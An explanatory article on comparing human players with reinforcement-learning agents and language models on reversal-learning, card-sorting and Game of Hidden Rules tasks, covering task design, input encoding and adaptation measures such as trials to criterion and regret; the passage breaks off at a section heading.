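# Comparing humans and reinforcement-learning agents on the same task

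## What is being compared, and why on one task

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards. Psychologists use the term for something people and animals do, and computer scientists use it for a family of algorithms. Some researchers give people and these algorithms the same task, often change its rewards or rules partway through, and compare how each adjusts.

In the simplest case, the player presses one of two buttons on every trial. One button gives a point on 80% of presses and the other on 20%, and nobody tells the player which is which. After forty trials the odds swap without warning. A person plays this on a screen, and a program plays it through a few lines of code. Psychologists call the task probabilistic reversal learning and have run versions of it with people, monkeys and mice. Woo, Balaji and Soltani (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding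 Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty*, ran simulated learners on this schedule in blocks of 80 trials.

The same few terms describe this task and much larger ones. The program is an agent, which chooses actions in an environment and receives observations and rewards. The person is a human player. In this task, an action is a button press and the reward is 1 or 0. The state is the situation in which the player chooses, such as the position of everything in play in a video game. In the button task, the screen looks the same on every trial, and the part of the state that matters, which button is currently better, is hidden. The reward contingency is the relation between an action and the chance or size of the reward that follows it, such as an 80% chance of reward for the left button. A reversal is an unannounced swap of contingencies. A policy is the rule a player uses to choose an action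 from what it has observed. In *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the policy as a function π that gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is to find the π with the highest expected total reward. Adaptation is the change in behaviour that follows a change in the task.

A very small learning rule is enough to play the button task. The agent keeps a value Q for each button, its running estimate of what a press is worth, and after each press it updates the value of the button it chose:

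Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward just received, and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. The bracket is the prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. Suppose α is 0.3, the left button has often given a reward and has a value of 0.8, and the right button has a value of 0.2. The odds swap, and the agent presses left and gets nothing. The prediction error is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8, and the left button's new value is 0.8 + 0.3 × (−0.8) = 0.56, which is still higher than the right button's. Three more misses in a row lower it to 0.39, 0.27 and 0.19, so it takes four misses to fall below the right button's value. With α at 0.9, one miss would be enough, but the agent would also abandon a good button every time a press gave no reward, which at these odds happens on one press in five.

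The agent usually turns its values into choices with a method called softmax, which makes the probability of pressing left 1/(1 + e^(−β(Q_left − Q_right))), where β sets how strictly the agent follows its values. With β at 5, the agent in the example presses left 95% of the time before the miss and 86% after it.

The main reason for using one task is that the odds affect how quickly any player can switch. If the better button always gives a reward and the other never does, one miss proves that the swap has happened. At 80/20, a miss is only four times as likely from the bad button as from the good one, so a player who had put the chance of a swap at 5% should raise it to about 17% after one miss. A person who switches after one miss in the certain version therefore can't be meaningfully compared with a program that needs five trials in the 80/20 version. Software now makes it fairly easy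 to give both the same task. *NiceWebRL* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a library that turns environments written for agents into online experiments, so that people and algorithms run on the same code.

### Four kinds of agent

The word "agent" covers programs that have little in common. To judge a comparison, a reader needs to know what changes inside the program during the test. Researchers can't switch off a human player's learning during a test, as they can with a program.

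Many psychological studies fit a small learning model to a person's choices. The researcher takes a rule like the one above and searches for the α and β that make the person's recorded presses most probable. During the test, the Q values change after every trial while α and β stay fixed. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) demonstrates this with two slot machines that pay 20% and 80% of the time. It also fits alternatives such as win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats a press that paid and switches after one that did not. Comparing the fits suggests which rule a player was following. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) reports that, in a two-option task where rewards were certain, win-stay-lose-shift described people best, while a more gradual value-learning rule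 described macaques best.

A fitted model describes the person and is awkward to use as an opponent. A good fit can also be misleading, because people mostly press what they pressed last time. A model that repeats the person's previous press therefore predicts the next one reasonably well without adapting to anything. Letting the model play by itself tests whether it adapts. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) did this with Centaur, a language model that its developers had fine-tuned on records of people's choices in psychology experiments. The paper reports that in some runs Centaur settled on one option early and kept choosing it through the reversal at trial 50.

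A deep network trained from scratch on the task starts with random parameters, often millions of them, and training adjusts them over an enormous amount of play. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested networks that had each trained on an Atari game for 200 million frames, about 39 days of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second. The researchers then changed the games, mostly to make them easier (in one, all the cars on the road the player must cross stand still), and the networks' scores fell. The networks had a frozen policy, meaning that their parameters were not updated during the test, so they responded to what was on the screen but did not learn from playing. The human players had fifteen minutes on the changed game and could learn throughout. The result is good evidence that the networks'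 skill did not carry over to the changed games, but the test did not measure how fast they would have recovered with further training.

Some agents can be trained to adapt while their weights stay frozen. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a small recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from step to step, on 20,000 two-button games of 100 trials each, with new reward odds for every game. On each trial the network received its last press and the reward that had followed. They then froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new games. It still learned which button was better, and it lost less reward than two standard algorithms for the problem, though more than the optimal strategy. (These results come from the five best of 100 training settings.) Without the reward as an input, it performed at chance. During the test, a memory-based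 agent like this learns by changing its memory, not its weights, which researchers call in-context adaptation.

Whether this counts as learning is partly open. Early agents of this type coped only with tasks close to those they were trained on. Moeini and colleagues mention the hypothesis that the network may be recognising which training task a new one resembles, then acting as if it were that task. From outside, this looks like very fast adaptation, but it should fail on a task unlike any in training, so a study of a memory-based agent needs to report the training tasks.

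A pretrained language model also adapts in context, though no one trained it to do so. The researcher writes the task out as text. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave each model the full list of earlier stimuli, responses and outcomes, followed by the current stimulus, and took the model's next word as its choice. The parameters stay fixed, so any adaptation comes from the growing record. It is hard to establish what a model has already learned about the task from its training text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, reworded the instructions and redesigned the payoffs of classic psychological tests because the models might have memorised the originals.

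Often the model also runs inside a harness, software that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Part of the learning can then happen outside the model. *Tycho* (Lehmann, 2026) presents a system for unfamiliar puzzle games in which a language model can write a program that simulates the game in progress and consult it before moving. The results of that experiment measure the model and its harness together, not the model alone.

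### Who scores higher, who adapts faster, and whether they adapt alike

Studies of this kind test one or more of three things: which player scores higher, which adapts faster after a change, and whether the two adapt in the same way. Authors and readers easily confuse these questions. Li and colleagues' card-sorting experiment is a good example of how the three can have different answers.

The player matches items to cards by colour, shape or number, and is told only "correct" or "incorrect". After eight correct matches in a row, the rule changes without notice. Li and colleagues gave 64 rounds of this task to 120 people and to five language models from 2024 and early 2025. Four of the models made more correct matches than the people did, and the fifth, DeepSeek-R1, about equalled them. The evidence that the four also adapted faster to rule changes is weaker than it looks. They needed fewer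 rounds than people to complete the first run of correct matches, but that run comes before any rule change, so it measures initial learning. The evidence for faster adaptation comes largely from a fitted model, in which the four showed greater sensitivity to reward and to punishment.

People made more stray errors than perseverative ones, which come from applying the old rule after it has changed. The four high-scoring models made more perseverative errors than stray ones. A nearly perfect player would show much the same pattern as the models. It would miss one match by using the old rule after each unannounced change, then have two rules left to choose from and guess wrong about half the time. The errors therefore show that these models played differently from people, but not that they were slow to abandon the old rule.

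*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) calls a system "human-level" if it matches people's accuracy, and "human-like" if it shares their errors, their uncertainty and their spread of responses. A system can be either one without being the other. Evidence that a system is human-like has to come from behavioural signatures, which are patterns that people reliably show in their sequences of choices, and these need careful interpretation. Zeng and Wang found that in some sessions both people and language models recovered from a hidden reversal after a single error, with very similar curves. But they had selected those sessions by accuracy on the trial right after the error, which guaranteed a sharp recovery at that point. Such sessions were clearly more common among people, which is a more informative result than the similarity of the curves.

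A player's score can also be measured separately from how fast it improves. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) let a memory-based agent and human players repeat each of 30 unfamiliar tasks several times, and measured both the score on a single attempt and the improvement over further attempts. The agent improved about as fast as the people, and sometimes faster. Because the people had complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores, the team drew a second graph that measures each kind of player against its own best result. That graph can still show who improves faster, but it can't show who scores higher because each kind of player has a different baseline.

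Total score, the number most studies report first, is a poor measure of adaptation. In the two-button task, a player who finds the better button at once but never notices the swap can expect 40 points from the 80 trials, with 32 from the first half and 8 from the second. Pressing at random also earns 40 on average. A player who picks the better button 95% of the time but presses the old one for ten trials after the swap can expect about 56 points, while one who catches on after two trials but is otherwise right only 80% of the time can expect about 53. Luck in the payouts alone has a standard deviation of about 3.6 points per block, so the quicker player would often match or beat the slower one over a single block.

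In larger tasks, the player's prior experience complicates the comparison. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that unlimited experience or built-in knowledge can produce high skill in a system that hardly generalises, and proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill, given what it started with. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built its benchmark of unfamiliar games on that idea. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score depends on how many actions a player needs to finish a game on first meeting it, compared with a human baseline. This brings the score much closer to a measure of adaptation, although it counts only moves in the game and not the reasoning between them.

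Even a well-measured gap may come from the test conditions rather than the players' abilities. Ying and colleagues cite Firestone's distinction between performance, what a player does in a given test, and competence, what it is able to do. Small changes to a test can affect performance. In the experiment behind *Sensorimotor features of a reversal learning task bias decision behavior* (2026), people played a 70/30 version of the two-option task with the computers either all within arm's reach or on separate tables, where each choice required walking. Their choices differed between the two setups even though the odds were the same.

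Changing a task's format can also change how people compare with machines. On the original ARC-AGI-3 games, people needed fewer steps than AI models. *DiG-bench* (2026) recast five of those games as short strings of text, and on these people took a median of 23 steps per level, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took 24. The text versions could not copy the logic exactly because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial, so part of the change in results may come from differences between the puzzles.

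## Designing a task that both kinds of player can attempt

If recasting a game as text can turn a human lead into a tie, the task must be designed as carefully as the players are chosen. A workable order is to state the claim, write the task as a decision process, decide what is hidden and what feedback the player gets, equalise the chance of succeeding at random, vary one structural feature at a time, and pilot the task with both kinds of player. The Game of Hidden Rules, a puzzle that researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison built to compare people with learning algorithms, illustrates every step. It also shows how a routine encoding choice can produce a result that seems to come from the task itself.

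In *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules*, Pulick, Menkov and colleagues (2023) tested people and two reinforcement-learning algorithms on 13 hidden rules. The player sees a 6×6 board with a bucket at each corner and eight or nine pieces, each with a shape and a colour. The player drags the pieces into the buckets one at a time, and the hidden rule determines which bucket takes which piece. A piece leaves play if the move is correct and returns to its place if it is wrong. Clearing one board is an episode.

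### Stating the claim

"People learn faster than agents" is a poor claim to design a task around, because testing it requires a measure of learning time that applies equally to both. The group behind the game, Bier, Kantor and colleagues, began with a narrower question. In *Can We Distinguish Machine Learning from Human Learning?* (2019), they looked for pairs of tasks where people learn A more easily than B but a machine learns B more easily than A. To test for such a reversal, a researcher only has to rank the tasks by difficulty for people and again for machines. If the two rankings agree, there is no reversal.

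What a study claims determines what its task must contain. A claim about how players recover from a rule change, for example, requires a task in which the rule changes partway through. The rule never changes in the 2023 experiment, where each result comes from one player learning one rule from scratch. The results are therefore evidence about how people and agents learn, but only indirect evidence about how they adjust when a rule changes.

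### Writing the task as a decision process

A Markov decision process is a standard way to write a task down: the possible states, the actions, what each action leads to, and the reward. "Markov" means that the state contains everything that affects what happens next. In the Game of Hidden Rules, an action takes the piece in row r and column c to bucket b, which gives 6 × 6 × 4 = 144 actions. The result of a move is certain. The reward is 0 for a correct move and −1 for a wrong one, and the agent looks for the policy π that maximises the expected discounted sum

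v(s) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

where R₀ is the reward for the next move and γ, the discount factor, sets how much later rewards count. Pulick and colleagues used a γ of 0.001. An error one move ahead therefore counted a thousandth as much as an error now, and the agents in effect tried only to get the next move right. People had a looser incentive: they could earn up to a dollar more for playing well.

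Most of the difficulty is in defining the state. Under a rule that fills the buckets in clockwise order, two identical boards can call for different moves, because the right bucket depends on where the last piece went. The board alone is therefore not a Markov state. The full history of boards and moves is one, but it is too large to feed to a small network, so the researchers gave the agents the current board and the last six successful moves. Two moves would not have been enough for one rule, which lets two moves in a row go anywhere. More memory generally helped with sequence rules, but it slowed the agents down on rules about shape and colour.

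An agent can look incapable if it isn't given the history of past moves. Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules*, rebuilt the game to fit a common software standard, under which the agent received only the current board. An agent that had learned the clockwise rule with the history failed to learn it without the history, though the rules and scoring were the same. People got no log of past moves either, but cleared pieces stayed in view under a check mark, and people could use their memory for the rest.

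### Fixing what is hidden and what feedback the player gets

The player doesn't know the rule but finds out immediately whether each move was correct. The feedback is always reliable, unlike the 80/20 payouts of the button task, so one rejected move is enough to rule out some possible rules. The researcher wrote the rule and so knows exactly what there is to learn. *Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence* (Mathew, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with image labelling, where researchers know the correct label but not which features of the picture make it correct.

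Pulick and colleagues started with four base rules:

- Under the shape rule, each of the four shapes has its own bucket.
- Under the quadrant rule, each piece goes to the bucket nearest its quarter of the board.
- Under the diagonal rule, pieces go alternately to the bottom-left and top-right buckets.
- Under the clockwise rule, the first piece goes to the top-left bucket and each later piece to the next bucket clockwise.

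The shape and quadrant rules are stationary because a move's correctness depends only on the piece and its position. Under the diagonal and clockwise rules, which are non-stationary, correctness depends on the correct moves already made. A wrong move does not advance the sequence. The term "non-stationary" can mislead, because the pattern never changes during play, as it would in a reversal task.

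### Equalising the odds and changing one thing

Under all four base rules, each piece has exactly one correct bucket at any moment, so a player choosing a bucket at random is right a quarter of the time. Keeping these odds equal matters because a rule can look easy merely because guessing works well on it. The larger set of rules in the 2026 study does not keep them equal. Under one of those rules, the player must remove pieces in reading order but may use any bucket, so a random move on a full board of nine is right one time in nine. A stricter version also requires the nearest bucket, which lowers the odds to one in 36. By calculation, a random player would average 36 errors per board under the looser version and 171 under the stricter one. When an agent takes longer to learn the stricter rule, the lower odds of guessing correctly may explain some of the delay.

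Changing one feature at a time is easier if the task has a compact notation. *The Game of Hidden Rules* (2022), the paper that introduced the game, presents control over each aspect of a rule as the game's main advantage. A rule consists of short entries with five fields: how many times the entry can be used, then the shapes, colours, positions and buckets it covers. The entry `(*, star, *, *, 0)` means that stars of any colour, in any position, go in bucket 0. Replacing the 0 with `[0,1,2,3]` lets stars go in any bucket without changing the rest of the rule. Replacing shapes with colours gives a rule that looks different but has the same logic. The agents performed essentially the same on the colour and shape rules, and people's results showed no significant difference either, so the findings don't seem to depend on shapes in particular.

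The base rules differ in more than one way. Going from the diagonal rule to the clockwise rule lengthens the sequence from two steps to four, but it also replaces a zigzag with a pattern familiar from clocks. Pulick and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing other four-step orders to separate the effect of length from that of familiarity.

Their second experiment keeps closer to the principle. Each base rule gets one or two more permissive versions, which accept every perfect way of playing the base rule and some other ways. The version of the shape rule with two buckets per shape departs slightly from this definition because the researchers rearranged its buckets for another experiment. A more permissive rule necessarily raises the odds of a lucky move, so those odds are not equal in this comparison as they were in the first.

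### Piloting with both kinds of player

A pilot should establish that people neither solve the task immediately nor all give up, and that the agents' performance levels off within the planned amount of training. In a preliminary study of their agents, Pulick and colleagues tried 20 ways of encoding the board and its history, with 20 runs for every combination of rule and encoding. No encoding was best on all the rules, and they chose one that did reasonably well on most. Even so, some of the final runs on the shape and colour rules never met the criterion for learning the rule.

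Human players sometimes picked up a piece and let go of it before reaching a bucket, and the researchers did not count these slips as errors. The program also prompted players to guess the rule after each board, but the guesses turned out to be an unreliable measure of understanding.

A side-by-side list of the settings for people and agents is worth making at this stage. On the sequence rules, people got boards of eight pieces, so a four-step cycle finished when the board did. The agents always got nine pieces, so each board ended one step into a new round of their clockwise cycle, which made their task slightly different from the people's.

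### Measuring mastery

About 25 people played each rule, for three to seven boards. The two algorithms, REINFORCE and DQN, were already old by 2023. REINFORCE, from 1992, uses a network that gives a probability for every action. After each board, it raises the probability of the moves that turned out better than average. DQN, which DeepMind made famous on Atari games in 2015, applies the value-learning idea of the button task, using a network to estimate the value of every action. It also relearns from stored moves as it plays. Each algorithm ran 50 times per rule, starting untrained with random weights and learning throughout. A DQN run lasted 4,000 boards and a REINFORCE run 60,000. At nine pieces a board, that is 36,000 correct moves for DQN and 540,000 for REINFORCE, while a person could make at most 63.

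The results are for these two algorithms and are weak evidence about current AI. Gallos (2026) reports in *Objective Metrics for AI Assurance* that earlier language models could not solve the game but recent ones do much better.

For people, the measure was the position of the first move in their first run of ten correct moves. A random player under a base rule completes ten given moves correctly with a probability of

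(1/4)¹⁰ = 1/1,048,576 ≈ 0.00000095

or about one in a million. A run can begin at many points, but even over 100 random moves the chance of such a run stays below one in 10,000. The threshold has a cost, however. Ten is more than the number of pieces on a board, so every run has to continue onto the next one. A person who stops after three boards of eight has made 24 correct moves and must begin the run by the fifteenth of them. Anyone who works out the rule on the last board counts as never having learned it.

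For agents, the measure was the total number of errors in the run. An agent counted as having learned the rule if it made no more than three errors in its last 150 boards. Agents that failed received a value higher than any successful run's, and people who never managed ten in a row received a similar placeholder. The statistical test (Mann-Whitney U) uses only the order of the values, so the size of the placeholder makes no difference.

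Neither measure converts into the other. In the sample records that Pulick and colleagues plot, a person begins the decisive run at move 34 and a DQN agent finishes with 305 errors. Dividing one number by the other would be meaningless, because only the person's number includes correct moves. A player who makes twelve errors in a row and none afterwards scores 13 on the human measure and 12 on the agents' measure. If the same twelve errors are spread among correct moves, the first score could be 40 and the second would still be 12. Researchers can still rank the rules by difficulty within each kind of player, since a higher score means a harder rule on both measures, and then compare the rankings.

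A run of ten correct moves is weaker evidence of mastery for an agent, because agents play for so long that they can produce one by luck. An agent that is right half the time will make ten correct moves in a row about once every 2,000 moves. The 2026 study measured both runs of ten and error rates for its agents. Under a rule that requires one piece of each shape in turn, with any bucket allowed, one agent typically began its first run of ten after 2,377 moves but needed about 14,000 boards to reach a steadily low error rate. On a shape-to-bucket rule, the same kind of agent took 9,413 moves and 403 boards. The two measures therefore rank the difficulty of these rules in opposite orders. When people and agents differ on which rule is harder, a researcher should check that the difference remains when the agents are scored both ways. Pulick and colleagues reported only total errors for their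 agents.

### What people and agents found hard

People did about equally well on the four base rules. The only significant difference among the six pairs of rules was that the diagonal rule appeared harder than the quadrant rule (p = 0.049). For both algorithms, all six pairs differed significantly (p < 0.001 for each), and the quadrant rule was easiest, followed by the diagonal, clockwise and shape rules.

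The flat human result is weaker evidence than it seems. With 25 people per rule, a test like this has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is large, roughly one where a random person on the harder rule would take longer than a random person on the easier rule 70% of the time. The one significant pair is also weak evidence, because six independent tests of equally hard rules would produce at least one such result about a quarter of the time. In that pair, the diagonal rule was harder than the quadrant rule for people, as it was for the agents. The base rules therefore give no example of the reversal that Bier and colleagues were looking for.

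Every permissive version was easier than its base rule for both algorithms. The table gives the results for people, where a small p-value is evidence that the permissive version was harder.

| Base rule | More permissive version | p-value for people |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | One shape can go in any bucket | 0.496 |
| Shape | Each shape has two buckets | 0.620 |
| Quadrant | Pieces in two quadrants can go anywhere | 0.322 |
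| Diagonal | Either bottom bucket, then either top bucket | 0.014 |
| Clockwise | Every second move can go anywhere | 0.001 |
| Clockwise | The last two of every four moves can go anywhere | below 0.001 |

Loosening a stationary rule made no detectable difference to people, but loosening a sequence made the sequence harder for them. The two clockwise results would remain significant after a strict correction for running six tests, but the diagonal result would not.

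This finding is more convincing for people than for agents, because both measures favour permissive rules. A random player on a nine-piece board makes 27 errors on average under the clockwise rule, but only 15 if every second move is free, so an agent's error total would fall even if it learned no faster. For people, the chance of making ten correct moves in a row by luck rises from one in a million to one in 1,024, yet they still took longer under the more permissive rule.

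### Testing the explanation

Pulick and colleagues suggest that a permissive rule helps a learner that gradually reinforces whatever works, because there are more ways to be right, but hurts a learner that uses errors to eliminate hypotheses, because it makes fewer errors. On their account, the algorithms learn by gradual reinforcement and people use a mixture of the two methods.

Two rows of the table allow a partial check of whether losing informative errors explains the added difficulty. Giving each shape two buckets and alternating between the bottom and top pairs both leave two of the four buckets open on every move, so a random player loses the same number of informative errors. If that loss fully explained the difficulty, both changes should have made the game harder for people, but only the alternating version shows any sign of it. The samples are small, and the two p-values don't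 prove that the effects differ, but the results suggest that the number of errors is not what matters most.

A better candidate is what a player can learn from a success. If each shape has two buckets and a star goes into the top-left one, every later star can go there too. Under a loosened sequence, a success may tell the player nothing about later moves. Suppose every second move is free, and a player puts a star in the top-left bucket and then, on the free move, a circle in the bottom-left. It now looks as if circles belong in the bottom-left, but the game may refuse the next circle there. Such accidents support wrong theories about shape, colour and position, which the player has to abandon one by one. Pulick and colleagues similarly say that the feedback may be consistent with many classes of rule.

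Familiarity could also explain the result. Clockwise order is a more obvious thing to try than "top-left, anywhere, bottom-right, anywhere". A player who tries clockwise order on the loosened version will make no errors, but the free moves no longer push players towards it. Gallos also reports that people find certain rules more easily and that machine learning lacks people's expectations about rules. Loosening an unfamiliar sequence, such as top-left, bottom-right, top-right, bottom-left, could separate the explanations. If people still found the looser version harder, familiarity could not be the main reason.

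The game provides little direct evidence that people were deducing anything, because the guesses that might have revealed it were unreliable, but other experiments make it plausible. *Learning what is relevant for rewards* tests the idea by having people assemble stimuli from three features for uncertain rewards. *Learning what is relevant for rewards via value-based serial hypothesis testing* reports signs that people both learned gradually and tested one hypothesis at a time, and that they tested hypotheses more when the instructions said fewer features mattered. Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025) describes a study that also tries to explain why the same person can look like a rule-based learner on one task and an incremental learner on another.

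The agents had little opportunity to deduce because the history they received listed only successful moves. A failed move could change an agent's weights, and DQN could not repeat it before the next success, but neither network ever received a record of what had failed. The difference between deductive people and inductive agents is therefore partly due to the information the researchers gave them.

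### How the encoding made the shape rule hard

The shape rule is about as simple as a rule can be for a person, but it was the agents' hardest base rule, which surprised Pulick and colleagues. They attribute the difficulty to how the agents received the board.

The encoding used eight lists of 36 numbers, one list for each shape and each colour. A star in cell 5 put a 1 in the fifth place of the star list, and a star in cell 20 put a 1 in the twentieth. Nothing in the input marked these as the same kind of object. The actions were also tied to cells, so "cell 5 to the top-left bucket" and "cell 20 to the top-left bucket" were unrelated outputs. An agent that had learned where to put a star in cell 5 had to learn it again for cell 20. With four shapes and 36 cells, there were 144 combinations to learn.

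Under the quadrant rule, by contrast, the correct bucket for a piece in cell 5 is always the same, whatever the piece is. Since the software stopped the agents from choosing empty cells, an agent could play perfectly by memorising 36 good actions out of the 144, without looking at shapes or colours. This fits the preliminary runs, in which performance on the quadrant rule hardly changed with the encoding of past moves or the amount of memory.

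In August 2026, Mathew and colleagues tested the effect of encoding directly. They trained two versions of a transformer (the type of network behind language models) from scratch with the same algorithm, advantage actor-critic. One version received the board as lists of cells, much as in 2023. The other received a list of objects, each with its own colour, shape and position, and chose an object and a bucket. The table gives the median of five runs for three of the 18 rules. "Moves" shows when the agent began its first ten correct moves in a row, and "boards" shows when its average error rate over ten boards first fell to 25% or less.

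| Rule | Cell encoding: moves | Cell encoding: boards | Object encoding: moves | Object encoding: boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest quadrant | 273 | 14 | 667 | 33 |
| Shape to bucket | 9,413 | 403 | 683 | 20 |
| Clockwise, from any bucket | 32,638 | 3,592 | 738 | 53 |

With the cell encoding, the shape rule took 34 times as many moves as the quadrant rule. With the object encoding, the two rules took almost the same number. The quadrant rule became slower to learn, as expected if memorising good cells no longer worked. The number of boards needed to learn the clockwise rule fell from thousands to 53.

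These figures cast doubt on the broadest reading of the 2023 results, that agents respond strongly to the logic of a task and people do not. With the object encoding, an agent's results varied almost as little across these three rules as people's had across the base rules, at least when measured in moves. This is not enough to say that the agent resembled people, because Mathew and colleagues ran no human players on these rules, the clockwise rule differs a little from the 2023 version, and rules about the order of shapes or colours remained very hard with either encoding.

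The study also does not show which part of the new encoding helped. Describing pieces as objects reduced the number of actions from 144 to 36, so the input and the action list changed together. Testing each input with each action list would separate their effects.

Mathew and colleagues also trained the agent with the cell encoding on boards that used only half the cells, in a checkerboard pattern, and then let pieces appear anywhere. Its error rate rose from roughly 25–35% to 55–75% on most rules. On the quadrant rules it exceeded 80%, which is worse than the 75% expected from random choice. The agent had learned which moves worked in particular cells rather than the rule. They tested the object-encoding agent differently, by raising the number of pieces from 9 to 16. Its performance fell only modestly on shape and colour rules but more on rules about order. Because the tests differ, they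 don't establish which agent generalises better overall.

### Moving from one rule to another

In the 2026 study, agents also trained on one rule before switching to another, which brings the game closer to a test of adaptation. The measure was the number of moves an agent took to reach its first run of correct moves on the second rule, divided by the number an untrained agent needed on that rule. A ratio below 1 means training on the first rule helped.

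With the object encoding, the ratios reflected how similar the rules were. Training on one bucket sequence helped with other sequences, and training on one shape or colour rule helped with others of that type, but switching between the two types usually slowed the agent down. The cell encoding gave erratic results. In some cases, an agent already trained on the clockwise rule took longer to learn that same rule again than an untrained agent did.

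The effects were largest on rules that combine two simpler ones. One such rule requires removing pieces in reading order and putting each in the nearest bucket. After training on both parts separately, the object-encoding agent learned the combination in about a fifth of the usual number of moves, while the cell-encoding agent gained little. But irrelevant training could also slow the object-encoding agent more. On a rule combining colours with a clockwise sequence, some unrelated training made it take more than three times as long as starting fresh, compared with 1.2 to 1.8 times for the cell-encoding agent. Mathew and colleagues call these results exploratory because they made hundreds of comparisons with few runs for each.

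Effects of this size are a reason to treat a player's first rule separately from later ones. Pulick and colleagues gave each human player three rules but used only the first in their 2023 results, leaving the others for later work on transfer. Gallos reports that transfer works differently in people and AI but gives no figures. To measure that difference, a researcher would have to give people and agents the same rules in the same order, then compare their performance on each new rule with that of players who started with that rule.

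## Changing the rewards and measuring how fast behaviour follows

Moving a player from one hidden rule to another shows how earlier learning carries over to a new task. In most studies of adaptation, the change is smaller. The researcher keeps the same buttons, cards or rooms, changes the rewards without notice, and records how long the player's behaviour takes to adjust. What counts as adjusting depends on the kind of change.

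### Kinds of change

The simplest change is a single reversal. In *Reinforcement learning under uncertainty*, Ez-zizi, Farrell and colleagues distinguish expected uncertainty, which is luck a player can get used to, such as a button that gives a reward 80% of the time, from unexpected uncertainty, which is a sudden change that makes earlier learning wrong. A single reversal tests how a player copes with a change that nothing in the task has prepared it for. However, it gives each player only one chance to adapt. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* tested the language model Centaur this way.

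After repeated reversals, an attentive player learns that the buttons' rewards swap, and later reversals test how well it uses that knowledge. The researcher can schedule reversals after a fixed number of trials, at random, or whenever the player reaches a criterion such as eight correct choices in a row. A fixed schedule lets a player count trials and anticipate the swap. With a criterion, players who learn quickly get more reversals than slow ones, and so more practice.

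Payoffs can also drift. A task with several options of unknown payout is called a bandit, after the slot machine, and one whose payouts keep moving is a restless bandit. In a widely used version with four options, the average payout μ of each option changes after every trial:

μ(t+1) = 0.9836 × μ(t) + 0.0164 × 50 + random noise

Each option's average reward moves 1.6% of the way back towards 50 points and then shifts by a random amount, so there is no single change from which to count trials. The task tests whether a player keeps checking options it has not tried for a while.

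In card sorting, the matching rule switches without notice. When two buttons swap rewards, a player who gives up the old choice has only one other to try, but a card sorter who gives up "colour" still has to find out whether "shape" or "number" has replaced it. The test therefore measures how fast a player finds the new rule as well as how fast it drops the old one. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) describes a version with a fourth rule, background colour, in which the first card after a switch can fit more than one rule. A player still using the old rule may then be told "correct", so its next mistake would look like slow adaptation even though it had no evidence of a change.

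Finally, the researcher can change only the rewards and keep the rest of the world the same, as when a courier who knows a town gets a new delivery address. This tests whether the player has learned anything about the world that is still useful when the goal changes.

Some players should go through the same session without the change, whatever it is. Ez-zizi and colleagues switched the rule halfway for twelve of their 24 players and kept it the same for the other twelve. A control group like this lets researchers separate the effect of the switch from fatigue or ordinary drift in behaviour.

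### What to count

Trials to criterion is the number of trials a player needs after the change to reach, say, eight correct choices in a row. It is easy to understand, but it measures steadiness as well as speed. To make eight correct choices in a row at 80/20, a player must find the better button and then stay on it seven times, even after losses. A player who leaves after half of those losses succeeds on 48% of attempts (0.9⁷), while one who leaves after a tenth of them succeeds on 87% (0.98⁷). The first player therefore gets a worse result even if it notices reversals sooner.

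Counting errors after the reversal is a more direct measure, if the count starts from the first feedback that could have revealed the change. In card sorting, perseverative errors occur when a player keeps following the old rule. The opposite error, called failure to maintain set, occurs when a player changes strategy after five or more correct matches without having been told "incorrect". Li and colleagues found similar rates of this second error in people and language models.

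The win-stay rate is the share of rewarded choices that a player repeats, and the lose-shift rate is the share of unrewarded choices after which it changes. The best value for each rate depends on the task. When rewards are certain, a perfect player shifts after every loss, but at 80/20 it should stay with the better button after most losses. Both rates also depend on how often the player switches overall. Woo and colleagues correct for this with a measure from information theory. They calculate how much knowing the last outcome reduces uncertainty about whether the player will stay or switch, then divide by the total uncertainty. A result of 1 means that the last outcome fully predicts whether the player stays or switches, and 0 means that it doesn't help predict this.

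"Perseveration" can also mean a tendency to repeat earlier choices regardless of the rewards they brought. This is easy to confuse with perseverative errors, but a player can have this tendency even in a task that never changes. Modellers usually represent it as a bonus, ρ, that the softmax rule adds to the value of the option just chosen or of options chosen often recently.

Regret is the reward lost against an ideal player:

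regret = Σ (reward of the best option on trial t − reward of the chosen option on trial t)

At 80/20, each press of the worse button earns 0.6 points less on average than a press of the better one. The ideal player in this formula knows the odds at every moment, which no real player can. A fairer benchmark is the best strategy that uses only the information the player has. In a 75/25 reversal task, *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* compared 37 people with a rule that switches after two losses in a row, the best of the rules that wait for a fixed number of losses. People chose the better option on 71.6% of trials and the rule on 73.9%. Since a wrong choice earns half a point less on average at these odds, people earned about 0.142 points per trial less than the ideal player, and the rule earned 0.131 less. More than nine-tenths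 of people's apparent regret therefore came from not knowing when the odds would swap.

Regret also combines the reward lost to initial learning, recovery after a change and everyday slips. To isolate adaptation, researchers line up all the reversals and plot the proportion of correct choices on each trial before and after.

### An 80/20 reversal in numbers

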